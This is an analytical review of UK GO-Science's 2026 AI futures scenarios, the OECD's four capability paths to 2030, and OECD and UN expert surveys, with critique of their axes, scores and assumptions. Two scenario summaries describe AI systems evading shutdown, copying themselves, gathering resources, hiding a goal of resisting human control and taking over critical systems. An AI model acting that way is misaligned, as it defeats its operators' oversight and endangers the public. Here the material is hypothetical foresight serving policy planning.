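The three areas leave out technical safety, although the public put safety first. The concluding chapter adds it and calls for a better understanding of how models work internally, definitive answers on what they can do, and safeguards that are harder to bypass.

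GO-Science left three choices open: how freely to release powerful models, how fast AI should develop, and how to share the gains. On speed, at least, the workshop participants clearly wanted developers to start with safety and move slowly towards more capable systems.

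## What the UK changed in its 2026 scenarios

By 2026, part of the first UK set was out of date. In its lowest-capability outcome for 2030, AI responds to requests under human oversight, but leading systems could already plan and carry out long tasks largely on their own. GO-Science rewrote all five scenarios with DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and published the new versions on 15 June 2026.

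Thirteen government departments and agencies contributed to the workshops, and 16 outside experts advised the team or reviewed drafts. Two of the 16, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, worked for companies that build AI models. These companies had a smaller presence than in 2023, when the acknowledgements named seven people from Google DeepMind alone. GO-Science reports no new workshops with the public.

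GO-Science says it used the same method as before. It describes reviewing the uncertainties, rewriting the evidence and redrawing the axes. A sixth axis raises the number of possible combinations from 32 to 64, but GO-Science reports no new shortlist or vote. Four of the new scenarios have a clear predecessor, so it probably revised the old set rather than starting again from the full list.

### Three capability trajectories

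The 2026 set starts from three *capability trajectories*, which are descriptions of how AI capability develops up to 2030. Two scenarios follow the slow trajectory, two follow the middle one, and only Take-Off follows the fast one.

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Level with the average person at most tasks, far ahead of experts in some fields | Better than experts at virtually all tasks |
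| Length of task | Days, in fields such as software | A month or longer | Any length |
| Learning after release | Basic | Regular automated retraining | Continuous |
| Research on AI itself | AI speeds it up | AI does a large share, with diminishing returns | AI does it and improves itself rapidly |
| Robots | Repetitive work in factories | Some work around people, mostly in industry | Complex work in many industries |
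| Futures | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |

Even on the slow path, progress slows only after 2028, so AI still writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Officials therefore can't use the scenarios to explore what would happen if AI stopped improving now, a possibility that the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues did not rule out.

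AI on the middle path is also more advanced than the path's name suggests, and seems to meet GO-Science's definition of AGI. GO-Science put early AGI at the top of its capability scale in 2023 and now rates it 3 out of 5. The office avoids the term in its stories and advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, since nobody agrees on a precise definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

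The scenarios diverge late, with both slow futures losing momentum after 2028 and Transformation Economy and Take-Off reaching their full capability from 2029. A department that tracked only AI capability might struggle to tell several of the futures apart until 2028, and would then have about two years left. GO-Science tells readers to work out what they would need to measure, but does not suggest any indicators.

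### The five futures

In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and good data and the limits of existing model designs hold AI back. A fall in AI company valuations in 2028 tightens credit and ruins many start-ups but does not cause a British recession. Firms use AI widely but restrict what it may do alone, partly because of legal liability. Populist parties campaign against AI. Job losses mostly affect junior staff. Cyber defences generally keep up with attackers, but hostile states send AI agents to argue with voters online before elections.

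Open Frontier has the same level of capability. Conflict in East Asia limits the supply of computing power, so businesses turn to open-weight models that need less of it and perform nearly as well as closed ones. Prices stay low and Britain depends less on the United States, while most of the world outside the US and Europe runs on Chinese systems. Criminals and states automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Occasionally operators lose control of an AI system, which then coordinates many copies of itself, gathers resources and evades shutdown. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

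In Augmented Growth, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use it to increase output without drastic staff cuts. Unemployment is stable and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), have agreed safety standards in response to earlier accidents and attacks, though they suspect some countries of evading them. Many workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails.

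In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable from 2029, but two American companies develop the systems most people rely on, and firms hand whole projects to AI agents. Only half of the people whose jobs disappear find new ones, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. British firms pay foreign suppliers for AI and computing power, so profits leave the country. AI becomes the decisive issue in politics.

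Take-Off begins when automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. The US government and the leading American companies form a partnership that gets the best systems first. The other Five Eyes countries wait several months for limited access, and the public waits several months more. During training, the leading system developed a hidden goal of resisting human control. Its operators are racing China and dismiss the warning signs, including a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. By 2030, the system controls critical systems.

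The headings of the stories give these scores:

| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access (5 = open) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security (5 = secure) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

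### Who buys the output

The first set of scenarios hardly explained its economics. The 2026 edition has a table of economic assumptions for each scenario and compares the speed of AI adoption with that of earlier technologies.

| Future | Speed of adoption | Firms using AI | Productivity | Growth and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Like electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion have integrated it | Modest gains, in early-adopting sectors | Modest uplift; spending broadly stable |
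| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority | Considerable gains, very uneven | Considerable uplift; spending under pressure |
| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s | About half | Substantial gains across the economy | Boom; most people's real wages rise |
| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | A majority | Substantial savings, partly lost to foreign AI firms | Growth falls as people spend less |
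| Take-Off | Unprecedented | Most | Gains without recent precedent | Rapid growth, mostly benefiting the wealthy |

In public workshops in 2023, participants asked how an economy could grow if the unemployed had no money to spend. GO-Science addresses this question in its 2026 scenarios. In Transformation Economy, unemployment and lower wages cancel nearly all the growth that AI would have brought, and profits going abroad reduce growth further. As an invented example, if AI would add 2 percentage points to annual growth, but weaker spending removed 1.9 points and profits going abroad removed another 0.3, the economy would grow 0.2 points more slowly than it would have without AI.

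In Take-Off, asset owners keep the economy going by buying luxury goods and investing, and Britain has a boom in AI infrastructure. But as in Transformation Economy, the leading systems are American and half of the displaced workers find no new job. GO-Science doesn't explain why profits leave Britain in Transformation Economy but don't drain its growth in Take-Off. One difference is that high energy prices and planning rules hold back British data centres in Transformation Economy, while physical and regulatory limits mostly cause no trouble in Take-Off. A minister testing planning reform would need to know how much of the boom depends on this difference.

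The shortage of computing power also helps to protect jobs in Augmented Growth. A government that tried to bring about this future by building data centres as fast as it could might remove one of those protections.

The scenarios contain few figures. For Augmented Growth, GO-Science says the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s. That is about 2.9 per cent a year (1.029¹⁰ ≈ 1.33), which is consistent with the scenario's return to the growth rates of the early 2000s.

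### Redrawing the scales

After comments from reviewers, GO-Science separated *labour displacement* from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. With two axes, the Augmented Growth scenario can score 4 for adoption and 2 for displacement, which is the combination it is meant to describe.

The office moved constraints such as chip and data shortages from the access axis to the capability axis because it thought they affected capability more directly. The old axis tied open access to plentiful chips, but Open Frontier can now combine open access with scarce chips. The change still oversimplifies a little, since in Augmented Growth the same shortages also slow adoption and limit job losses.

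GO-Science renamed the "safety" axis "security", which it says describes the subject more clearly. The axis changed more than the new name suggests, as misuse moved into it from the old axis for use and bias dropped out. GO-Science judged systems by social values in 2023, but now judges them by whether they act as their operators intend and stay under control. A recruitment system that discriminated exactly as its operator wanted would have counted against safety in 2023, but would probably not count against security now. None of the new edition's seven key findings mentions bias, although reducing it was a "low regret" action in the first edition.

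The 2026 scenarios now set the ends of every scale relative to the present and to what seems plausible by 2030. A 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security allows for some malicious use. This keeps the scales useful, but readers can't compare scores between editions. For example, Open Frontier scores 1 for capability, while its predecessor, the "Wild West", scored 3, even though the AI in Open Frontier is far more capable.

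The UK's 2026 scenarios require less cooperation for the top score of 5 on the cooperation scale. Countries no longer have to share resources, and they can score a 5 while competing strategically and building military AI, provided they agree on shared standards for governing it.

### What became of the old futures

Annex C of the new edition matches each scenario with the most similar earlier one and explains some of the changes in score. Comparing the two sets of scores shows four more changes that the annex leaves out.

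| First set | 2026 set | Changes GO-Science explains | Changes it does not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1 to 2; adoption down from 2 to 1 | |
| Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 | |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 | Capability down from 4 to 3; security down from 5 to 4 |
| Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Security down from 4 to 1; cooperation down from 2 to 1 | Access up from 1 to 2; adoption down from 5 to 4 |
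| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off; Augmented Growth takes its place | | |

Most of the stated reasons are sensible. Adoption rises in Transformation Economy because AI could hardly replace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it. It falls in Slow Burn because the office wanted that scenario to show the lowest plausible level of adoption for 2030. Capability falls in Open Frontier to show a slowdown, and cooperation falls in Take-Off because the AI race is one of that scenario's main themes.

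GO-Science says in the annex that the access score for Slow Burn rose to 2, but the story's heading gives 3, so one of them is a mistake. The story fits 3 better, because prices fall and open-weight models catch up. In the web version, a few of the text descriptions of the charts also differ from the headings by about a point. Security in Slow Burn is around 5 in the description but 4 in the heading, and cooperation in Augmented Growth is around 4 in the description but 5 in the heading. The descriptions look like estimates made by eye, so the headings are the better source for the scores. The economic uplift from adoption in Open Frontier is also "modest" in the summary but "considerable" in the table of assumptions.

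Merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Knife's Edge is the least convincing revision. GO-Science justified this by saying the two overlapped, and both did involve AI that people might fail to control. But their scores in the first set were 11 points apart, the second-widest gap in that set. Like Knife's Edge, Take-Off centres on a single leading system, and the main developers in it have stopped releasing open-weight models. The runaway agents of Unpredictable Advanced AI reappear in Open Frontier, but at the lowest level of capability. No scenario now combines the most capable AI with open access, so departments can't test how they would cope if anyone could download the world's best model.

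In other respects the new set covers a wider range of futures. The two closest futures (Transformation Economy and Take-Off) differ by a total of 8 points out of a possible 24 across all axes, compared with 5 out of 20 for the closest pair in the first set. The new set includes futures with middling access, and Take-Off adds the closed but unsafe future that the first set lacked. Neither set includes a future in which AI is both open and secure.

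### A good future, without British policy

GO-Science added Augmented Growth, a scenario in which AI goes fairly well, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It had left this kind of future out of its 2023 scenarios. Officials can now check whether a precaution would waste money in such a future.

The set is still policy-off, but Augmented Growth comes close to breaking that rule. In that scenario, the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, help set the safety standards that make the future secure. British citizens also benefit from transformed public services, which the government largely runs. If an official used the scenario to test a proposal for the UK to join international safety standards, the scenario would already include something very similar.

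It would have been more honest to drop the rule for this one future and list the British actions it needs. In 2023, the experts objected that a good future would need government action. Their objection was reasonable, and GO-Science does not say why it no longer applies.

### Admitted limits and missing odds

GO-Science acknowledges several weaknesses. The axes leave out some effects on society, such as loneliness and job quality, although the stories touch on them. Energy, data or computing power could limit AI in more futures than the set allows. Public trust might matter more than almost anything else, especially if it led governments to step in, but government action is outside the scope.

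GO-Science also acknowledges assuming that more capable AI generally brings wider adoption, since reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. All three futures with a capability score of 3 or more score 4 or 5 for adoption. It accepts that very capable AI could remain little used if access were restricted or if law and habit slowed adoption, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. Its evidence makes this seem quite likely, as only about one firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms less than a third of employees did. The first set included such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the merger removed it.

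GO-Science also assumes that the UK keeps its access to foreign models in the futures with high adoption, which matters a good deal to Britain. In Transformation Economy, access to the best systems depends partly on a country's alliances, but Britain keeps its access. One exercise that GO-Science recommends is adding a sudden shock to a scenario. A department could use the loss of foreign models as the shock, and probably should for any service that runs on an American model.

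GO-Science says that estimating likelihood is outside the report's scope, but it describes the middle path as a continuation of current trends and the others as departures from them, which many readers will take to mean that the middle path is most likely. One of its key findings is that a few large companies are expected to keep dominating frontier AI. This makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier, seem unlikely. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report for civil servants, presented the finding as something the government "expects", although every page of the GO-Science PDF carries a notice that the report is not a statement of government policy.

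If the office thinks some futures are more likely than others, giving rough odds would be more useful than hinting. The middle path covers both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so a department that plans for "current trends" could be preparing for either a boom or mass unemployment.

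## The OECD's four paths for AI capability to 2030

The OECD's working paper of 3 February 2026 covers only how capable AI systems might become, while GO-Science's futures also include economic and political consequences. Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths, called Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, using evidence available up to October 2025. Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, contributed to the paper, but it gives its authors' views and not an official OECD position.

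### What AI can do on each path

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do short, well-defined jobs that would take a person hours, but people have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. The systems have broad knowledge and can do some university mathematics, but they still hallucinate (state invented facts), lose track during long tasks and learn almost nothing after release. Robots handle simple tasks in tightly controlled places. AI keeps spreading through the economy because companies keep building products with existing models. Hobbs and colleagues compare this path to airliners, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

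In the Progress Slows scenario, AI systems are useful assistants. They reason like researchers on structured problems in mathematics and science, and can work on clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. They hallucinate less and remember key facts, but still struggle to learn new skills after release. Most robots remain in warehouses and laboratories. The historical parallel is antibiotic discovery, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as the easy finds ran out.

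In Progress Continues, AI can carry out many professional projects that would take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. People set the direction and limits, and the systems mostly handle the rest, including dealing with other people. Developers retrain the systems regularly and automatically, so they learn on the job to some extent. Some robots work outside factories and alongside people. AI is still worse at solving problems in messy physical or social settings than on a screen. The parallel for this scenario is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power roughly every two years for five decades.

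In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. AI systems pursue broad goals, revise them when circumstances change and learn continuously. Robots do complex work in many industries, but usually less well than people unless they were designed for that particular job. The scenario's historical parallel is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

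The four paths assume that AI's stronger and weaker abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Each path has two variants that relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Progress Continues, developers fail to improve memory, which also holds back social skills and problem solving. In "Digital-Only AI", robotics lags behind AI's other abilities. Variants of the two slower paths feature simple agents that can do small tasks on a computer and simple robots that can cope with clutter and changing light.

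Progress Accelerates has two variants, AGI and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues use a definition of AGI that requires human-level robots, unlike GO-Science's.

### The evidence behind the paths

AI systems scored slightly better than chance on a test of PhD-level science questions in 2023, and by 2025 they outperformed human experts. Expert graders rated the output of leading systems as equal to or better than human work 47.6 per cent of the time on tasks from 44 occupations. But those tasks were self-contained and precisely specified. Hobbs and colleagues caution that most tests leave out work that is long, vague or hard to check, which includes much of the work in a ministry.

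They then asked what could keep this progress going or stop it.

| Uncertainty | Reason to expect more progress | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's look possible by 2030 | Power supply may become a limit around 2030, and bigger models may bring smaller gains |
| Data | Video, audio and machine-generated examples add to the supply | Developers' need for data is growing faster than the web |
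| Training models to reason | It has brought rapid gains in mathematics and coding | The gains may not carry over to problems whose answers are hard to check |
| Algorithms | From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months | Researchers may already have found the easiest improvements |
| AI that helps to build AI | In trials at large companies, coding assistants raised developers' rate of work by 26 per cent | In another trial, experienced developers worked about 20 per cent more slowly with AI |
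| Learning after release | Larger working memories and stored notes partly make up for the lack of it | No current method comes close to the way people build up knowledge |

The paper also considers creativity, physical skills, water supplies, public opinion and regulation. Money is a factor in most rows of the table. The cost of computing to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 170 (2.8⁵ ≈ 172). Progress Continues therefore needs either investors willing to pay such sums or better algorithms that reduce the bill, rather than happening by default.

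### Turning a trend into four curves

Hobbs and colleagues made the paths concrete by extending METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, they started from a length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then applied a different rule to each path.

| Path | Rule | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The length doubles once more, then stays there | 4 hours |
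| Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | The length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | Over a month |

The 24-day figure comes from doubling 137 minutes eight times, which gives about 35,000 minutes. These are 24-hour days, so the total is about 585 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. The paper's summary describes such tasks as taking a person about a month. An official who takes that to mean a normal working month will underestimate the extrapolated ability by a factor of more than three.

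The starting point is also low. The same annex lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 217 minutes. Eight doublings from there give about 55,600 minutes, which is more than one calendar month. The authors stop their curves at one month because they think task length is a weak measure of ability beyond that point. A stall at 4 hours would also mean almost no progress from GPT-5.

Taken literally, the rule for Progress Accelerates would make task length infinite in under six years. Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on), so the total time approaches 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the scenario's date depends on it. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent faster than the last, in 2034 at 3 per cent, and by 2037 with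 steady doubling. The 2030 date is therefore a weak part of this path and a poor basis for a ministry's timetable.

The OECD paper applies the same rules to six other kinds of task, for which it has less data. In the Progress Continues scenario, the tasks AI can do by looking at a computer's screen and operating it grow from under two minutes to over a month, overtaking software engineering. This happens only because the observed doubling time was four months and the paper extends that trend for years. Driving, with a doubling time of 20 months, reaches only one day without human intervention.

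The paper describes these curves as a supplement to its other methods, which included a literature review, standard foresight techniques such as horizon scanning, and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics. Eight of the nine work at universities, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and one works at the UK's AI Security Institute. None is listed as working for a company that builds frontier models. This avoids the commercial interests present in GO-Science's 2023 exercise, but the interviewees may also know less about what those companies are about to release.

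The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios, which were revised afterwards. The group had also commented on the draft of an OECD survey that began in August 2023, according to the *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024).

### Nine scales for comparing AI with people

Task lengths are hard to apply to a conversation or a painting, so the paper also scores each path on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems computer scientists solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD developed the indicators over five years with more than 50 outside experts and released a beta version in June 2025. It also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release.

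| Scale | Rating, late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
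| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

*Metacognition* here means that a system can judge its own reasoning and identify gaps in its knowledge. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and the paper gives no rule for deriving them from the evidence or the task lengths.

On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, for example, a level 3 system can absorb huge amounts of data and apply what it has learned to new situations, but it cannot learn in real time. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places language models at this level. To reach level 4, a system would have to learn gradually from experience and recognise gaps in its own knowledge. Hallucinations disappear only at level 5. If a benefits office corrects a level 3 system's reading of a new rule, the system may repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless someone has stored the correction somewhere the system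 checks. A level 4 system would have learned from the correction.

Progress Slows stays at level 3 on this scale and Progress Continues reaches level 4. The level 4 score is generous, because systems in that scenario only approximate continuous learning by combining very large working memories, databases of key facts and frequent retraining. Whether that counts as level 4 depends on how strictly the reader applies the scale, and the OECD gives two standards. The OECD overview says a system must reliably have most aspects of a level, while *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says it can simulate all of them. Language models received a 3 for language under the looser standard, despite weak analytical reasoning and a tendency to hallucinate, and would probably have received a 2 under the stricter one.

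The nine scores in the late-2024 column also don't describe any one system, so a procurement official can't use them as a product profile. The OECD rated the best technology in each field. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models typically reach only level 2. The 2 for problem solving comes from specialised programs for jobs such as planning deliveries.

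Expert judgement fills many gaps in the scales. Language and vision have had formal tests for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few, and experts estimated the upper levels even where no good measure existed. The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with an average person or an expert. The OECD acknowledges these limits and asks researchers for corrections, which is reasonable for a beta version. Because of these limits, the difference between a 3 and a 4 may be much larger on one scale than on another.

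### The case for calling all four plausible

Hobbs and colleagues give no odds for the four paths and treat all of them as possible because the evidence doesn't rule any out. They list arguments for and against each path. Progress could stall because current methods reach their limits, investment falls, the public turns against AI or policy gets in the way. It could accelerate because AI systems are already improving the algorithms used to build AI, though a shortage of energy or computing power could hold it back, and new ideas may become harder to find.

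The conclusion leaves out some of what the experts said. The abilities they expected in 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some thought Progress Accelerates or even superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. Only some considered a stall plausible. They all accepted that a wide range of outcomes was possible, but the paper doesn't show that each of them considered all four paths plausible. Reporting how many of the nine found each path plausible would have helped readers without turning the paper into a forecast.

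Progress Stalls has the weakest case of the four scenarios, at least if technical limits are the cause. According to the OECD paper, some new algorithms are likely by 2030, and larger models would still bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Several sources of progress would have to fail together for AI capability to barely change in five years. A collapse in investment could more easily produce the same result, since it would slow most of those sources at once.

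The paper also sets no threshold for "plausible", and failing to rule a scenario out is a weak test of plausibility. This does little harm when the scenarios are used for stress-testing. A ministry that has signed a ten-year contract on the assumption that AI will keep improving should find out what happens if AI stops improving, and it can't do that with GO-Science's 2026 set.

Hobbs and colleagues accept that their four paths don't cover every possibility. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. In 2027 this would look exactly like the Progress Continues scenario, so a government that had picked its scenario by then would be planning for the wrong one.

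### A shared measure, and its limits

The scales give ministries a common vocabulary. If a health ministry and a transport ministry both plan for "advanced AI", one may mean a system that reads scans and the other a robot that repairs track. With the indicators, the first can say it expects vision at level 4 and the second that it needs manipulation at level 3. AI reaches both levels in Progress Continues and neither in Progress Slows. Because the levels refer to human abilities, which change little, a 4 should also mean the same thing in 2026 and 2030, whereas GO-Science's capability scores changed meaning between its two editions.

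A later OECD paper uses the scales to estimate how close current AI is to having the abilities each occupation requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD cautions that this does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

The four paths don't specify who would own the AI systems in 2030, which countries could use them or who would lose work. GO-Science's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy futures show how much such things matter when AI capability is the same. Hobbs and colleagues discuss ownership, geopolitics and public opinion, but mainly as factors that might speed up or slow down progress. They also don't give a price for using AI, although a ministry would plan very differently if a month's work cost £50 rather than £50,000. The scales measure ability, so two systems could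 have identical scores even if only one stayed under its operator's control.

The OECD paper is intended as a baseline for governments to build on, and it refers readers to earlier OECD work on AI governance for the wider factors. This approach is reasonable if someone then adds those factors to the scenarios. A labour ministry could write two versions of Progress Continues, one in which firms use AI to expand and one in which they use it to cut staff. Without that step, the ministry would have a detailed account of the technology but nothing to test a retraining policy against.

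The scores are also too coarse for some uses. In the Progress Slows story, a person must define each task and review important decisions, while in Progress Continues the system could handle a whole case within set limits. That difference seems relevant to a tax office that mainly wants AI to answer letters and calls. But both scenarios score 4 for language and 3 for social interaction, so the office might conclude from the scores that it doesn't matter which one happens.

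The biggest practical problem is that the ratings age quickly. The OECD's experts set them in November 2024, judging GPT-4o and a preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The paper labels the difference between those ratings and its 2030 scores "change from 2025", although it says elsewhere that the ratings reflect late 2024. Any improvement during 2025 therefore counts as progress still to come. Part of the one-level rise in problem solving under Progress Slows may have happened before the paper came out, and the scores for Progress Stalls, which is meant to hold AI at its 2025 level, may be too low.

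The OECD foresaw this and promised regular updates, the first at the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts and a study of which abilities might be close to a breakthrough. It argues that a framework based on human abilities stays useful while individual tests become obsolete. That is true of the scales but not of the ratings, and the February 2026 paper still relied on ratings from November 2024. A ministry that uses the four paths should first ask its own technical staff to rate the best systems it can test, then use those ratings as the starting point for the paths to 2030.

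## Futures drawn from expert surveys at the OECD and the United Nations

Before it wrote its four capability paths, the OECD tried building futures from a survey. It gave a large group of experts a long list of things AI might bring, asked them to score each one, and assembled futures from the items with the highest scores. The United Nations surveyed experts on AI risks in 2024. A survey can include far more people than a small team of scenario writers, and it can show where experts disagree. But it produces a list, and someone still has to work out how the items would fit together.

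### How the OECD scored 131 items

The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. Under the *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the group was to identify milestones for advanced AI, its longer-term benefits and risks, and policies that could steer it. The *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) proposed starting with a stocktake of possible risks, benefits and policy approaches.

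Staff collected candidate items from research and earlier events, and members commented on a draft. The final survey had 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions). From August 2023, members scored each item from 0 to 10 on two scales. *Importance* meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. *Actionability* meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will.

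The importance scale combines probability and severity in one number. A respondent could give a 6 to both a modest harm that is almost certain and an unlikely catastrophe, although a ministry would prepare for them quite differently. In a later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks separately. The survey used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's.

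The OECD group's co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The group had more than 65 members by June 2024, but some may not have answered the survey. The OECD did not say how many people had responded when it described the early results in September 2023, and more answers came in afterwards. For a later survey on risk thresholds, the OECD (2025) reported 166 participants from its wider network of experts and 45 contributors to a public consultation.

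### Two lists of futures

Hamish Hobbs, who later co-wrote the four capability paths, turned the early scores into futures. He started with the 20 per cent of items that members rated most important and used those in the top half of the actionability scale. The result was six desirable and six undesirable conditions, arranged here so that opposites share a row:

| Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|
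| Developers train and release high-risk models under controls | Nobody governs high-risk models |
| Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI | Such tools are lacking |
| Countries cooperate on safety and ethics | Countries race, and standards fall |
| Many people share the benefits | A select few get the benefits |
| Controls prevent excessive concentration of power | AI concentrates power in harmful ways |
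| The public and civil society oversee AI | Malicious actors frequently misuse AI |

The first five rows each pair a good outcome with a bad one, much like the axes GO-Science was drawing up at about the same time. Like those axes, they would give 32 combinations. GO-Science looked for the combinations that made sense, whereas the OECD sorted the outcomes into a good list and a bad list. Neither list describes a mixture, such as excellent safety tools in the hands of two very powerful companies, though officials are more likely to face one.

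The actionability filter is a bigger problem. It removed risks that experts thought important but hard for governments to reduce, which are the risks a country most needs to prepare for. Members had already warned the OECD that readers might mistake "hard to act on" for "low priority". The filter makes more sense given how the OECD planned to use the lists. At a meeting on 9 November 2023, the group was to use scenarios built from them to look for policies that would lead towards the good conditions and away from the bad ones. This is close to backcasting, for which a future that governments cannot influence would be of little use.

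### The top tens of 2024

By June 2024 the group had listed 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD cut each list to ten for its report *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published that November. *AI's potential futures*, an OECD blog post about the report, numbers the items as follows, without stating that the numbers are ranks.

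| | Benefits | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| 4 | Help with global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
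| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Less competitive racing |
| 6 | Better information | Disasters in critical systems | Safety research |
| 7 | Better health care and education | Surveillance and loss of privacy | Preparing workers |
| 8 | Better jobs | Governments that can't keep up | A stronger civil society |
| 9 | Empowered citizens | Opaque systems and unclear accountability | Preventing concentration of power |
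| 10 | Transparent institutions | More inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

The list of benefits includes lower inequality and the list of risks includes higher inequality, which is reasonable because AI could cause either. But anyone writing a scenario has to decide which effect is stronger, or who gains and who loses, and explain why.

The survey's results on policies are more directly useful to officials. According to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter in its digital economy report, members agreed on the importance of five:

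- liability rules for harm that AI causes
- a duty on AI systems to disclose that they are AI
- research on evaluating AI and preventing accidents and misuse
- "red lines" that prohibit certain uses
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk models

Moratoriums or bans on advanced AI and international statements on AGI risks had less support. A minister could reasonably expect less expert opposition to a liability law than to a ban.

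One of the five measures, controlled training and deployment, became less prominent by the final report. The blog post's ten policies do not list it separately, and the closest is risk management. The OECD planned to have its working party of government delegates review the draft before publication. Delegates may have preferred the milder policy, or the staff may have merged two similar items.

### The UN's survey of 348 experts

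The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, formed in October 2023, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy surveyed experts from 13 to 25 May 2024 as part of a horizon-scanning exercise for the body. It invited people from its own and the body's networks, then added others through referrals, especially from regions that often have little say in AI debates. It received 348 responses from 68 countries.

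The questions covered the next 18 months, to roughly November 2025. Respondents said whether they expected AI development and adoption to speed up, and how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread. They then rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), and described in their own words which trends and vulnerable groups worried them.

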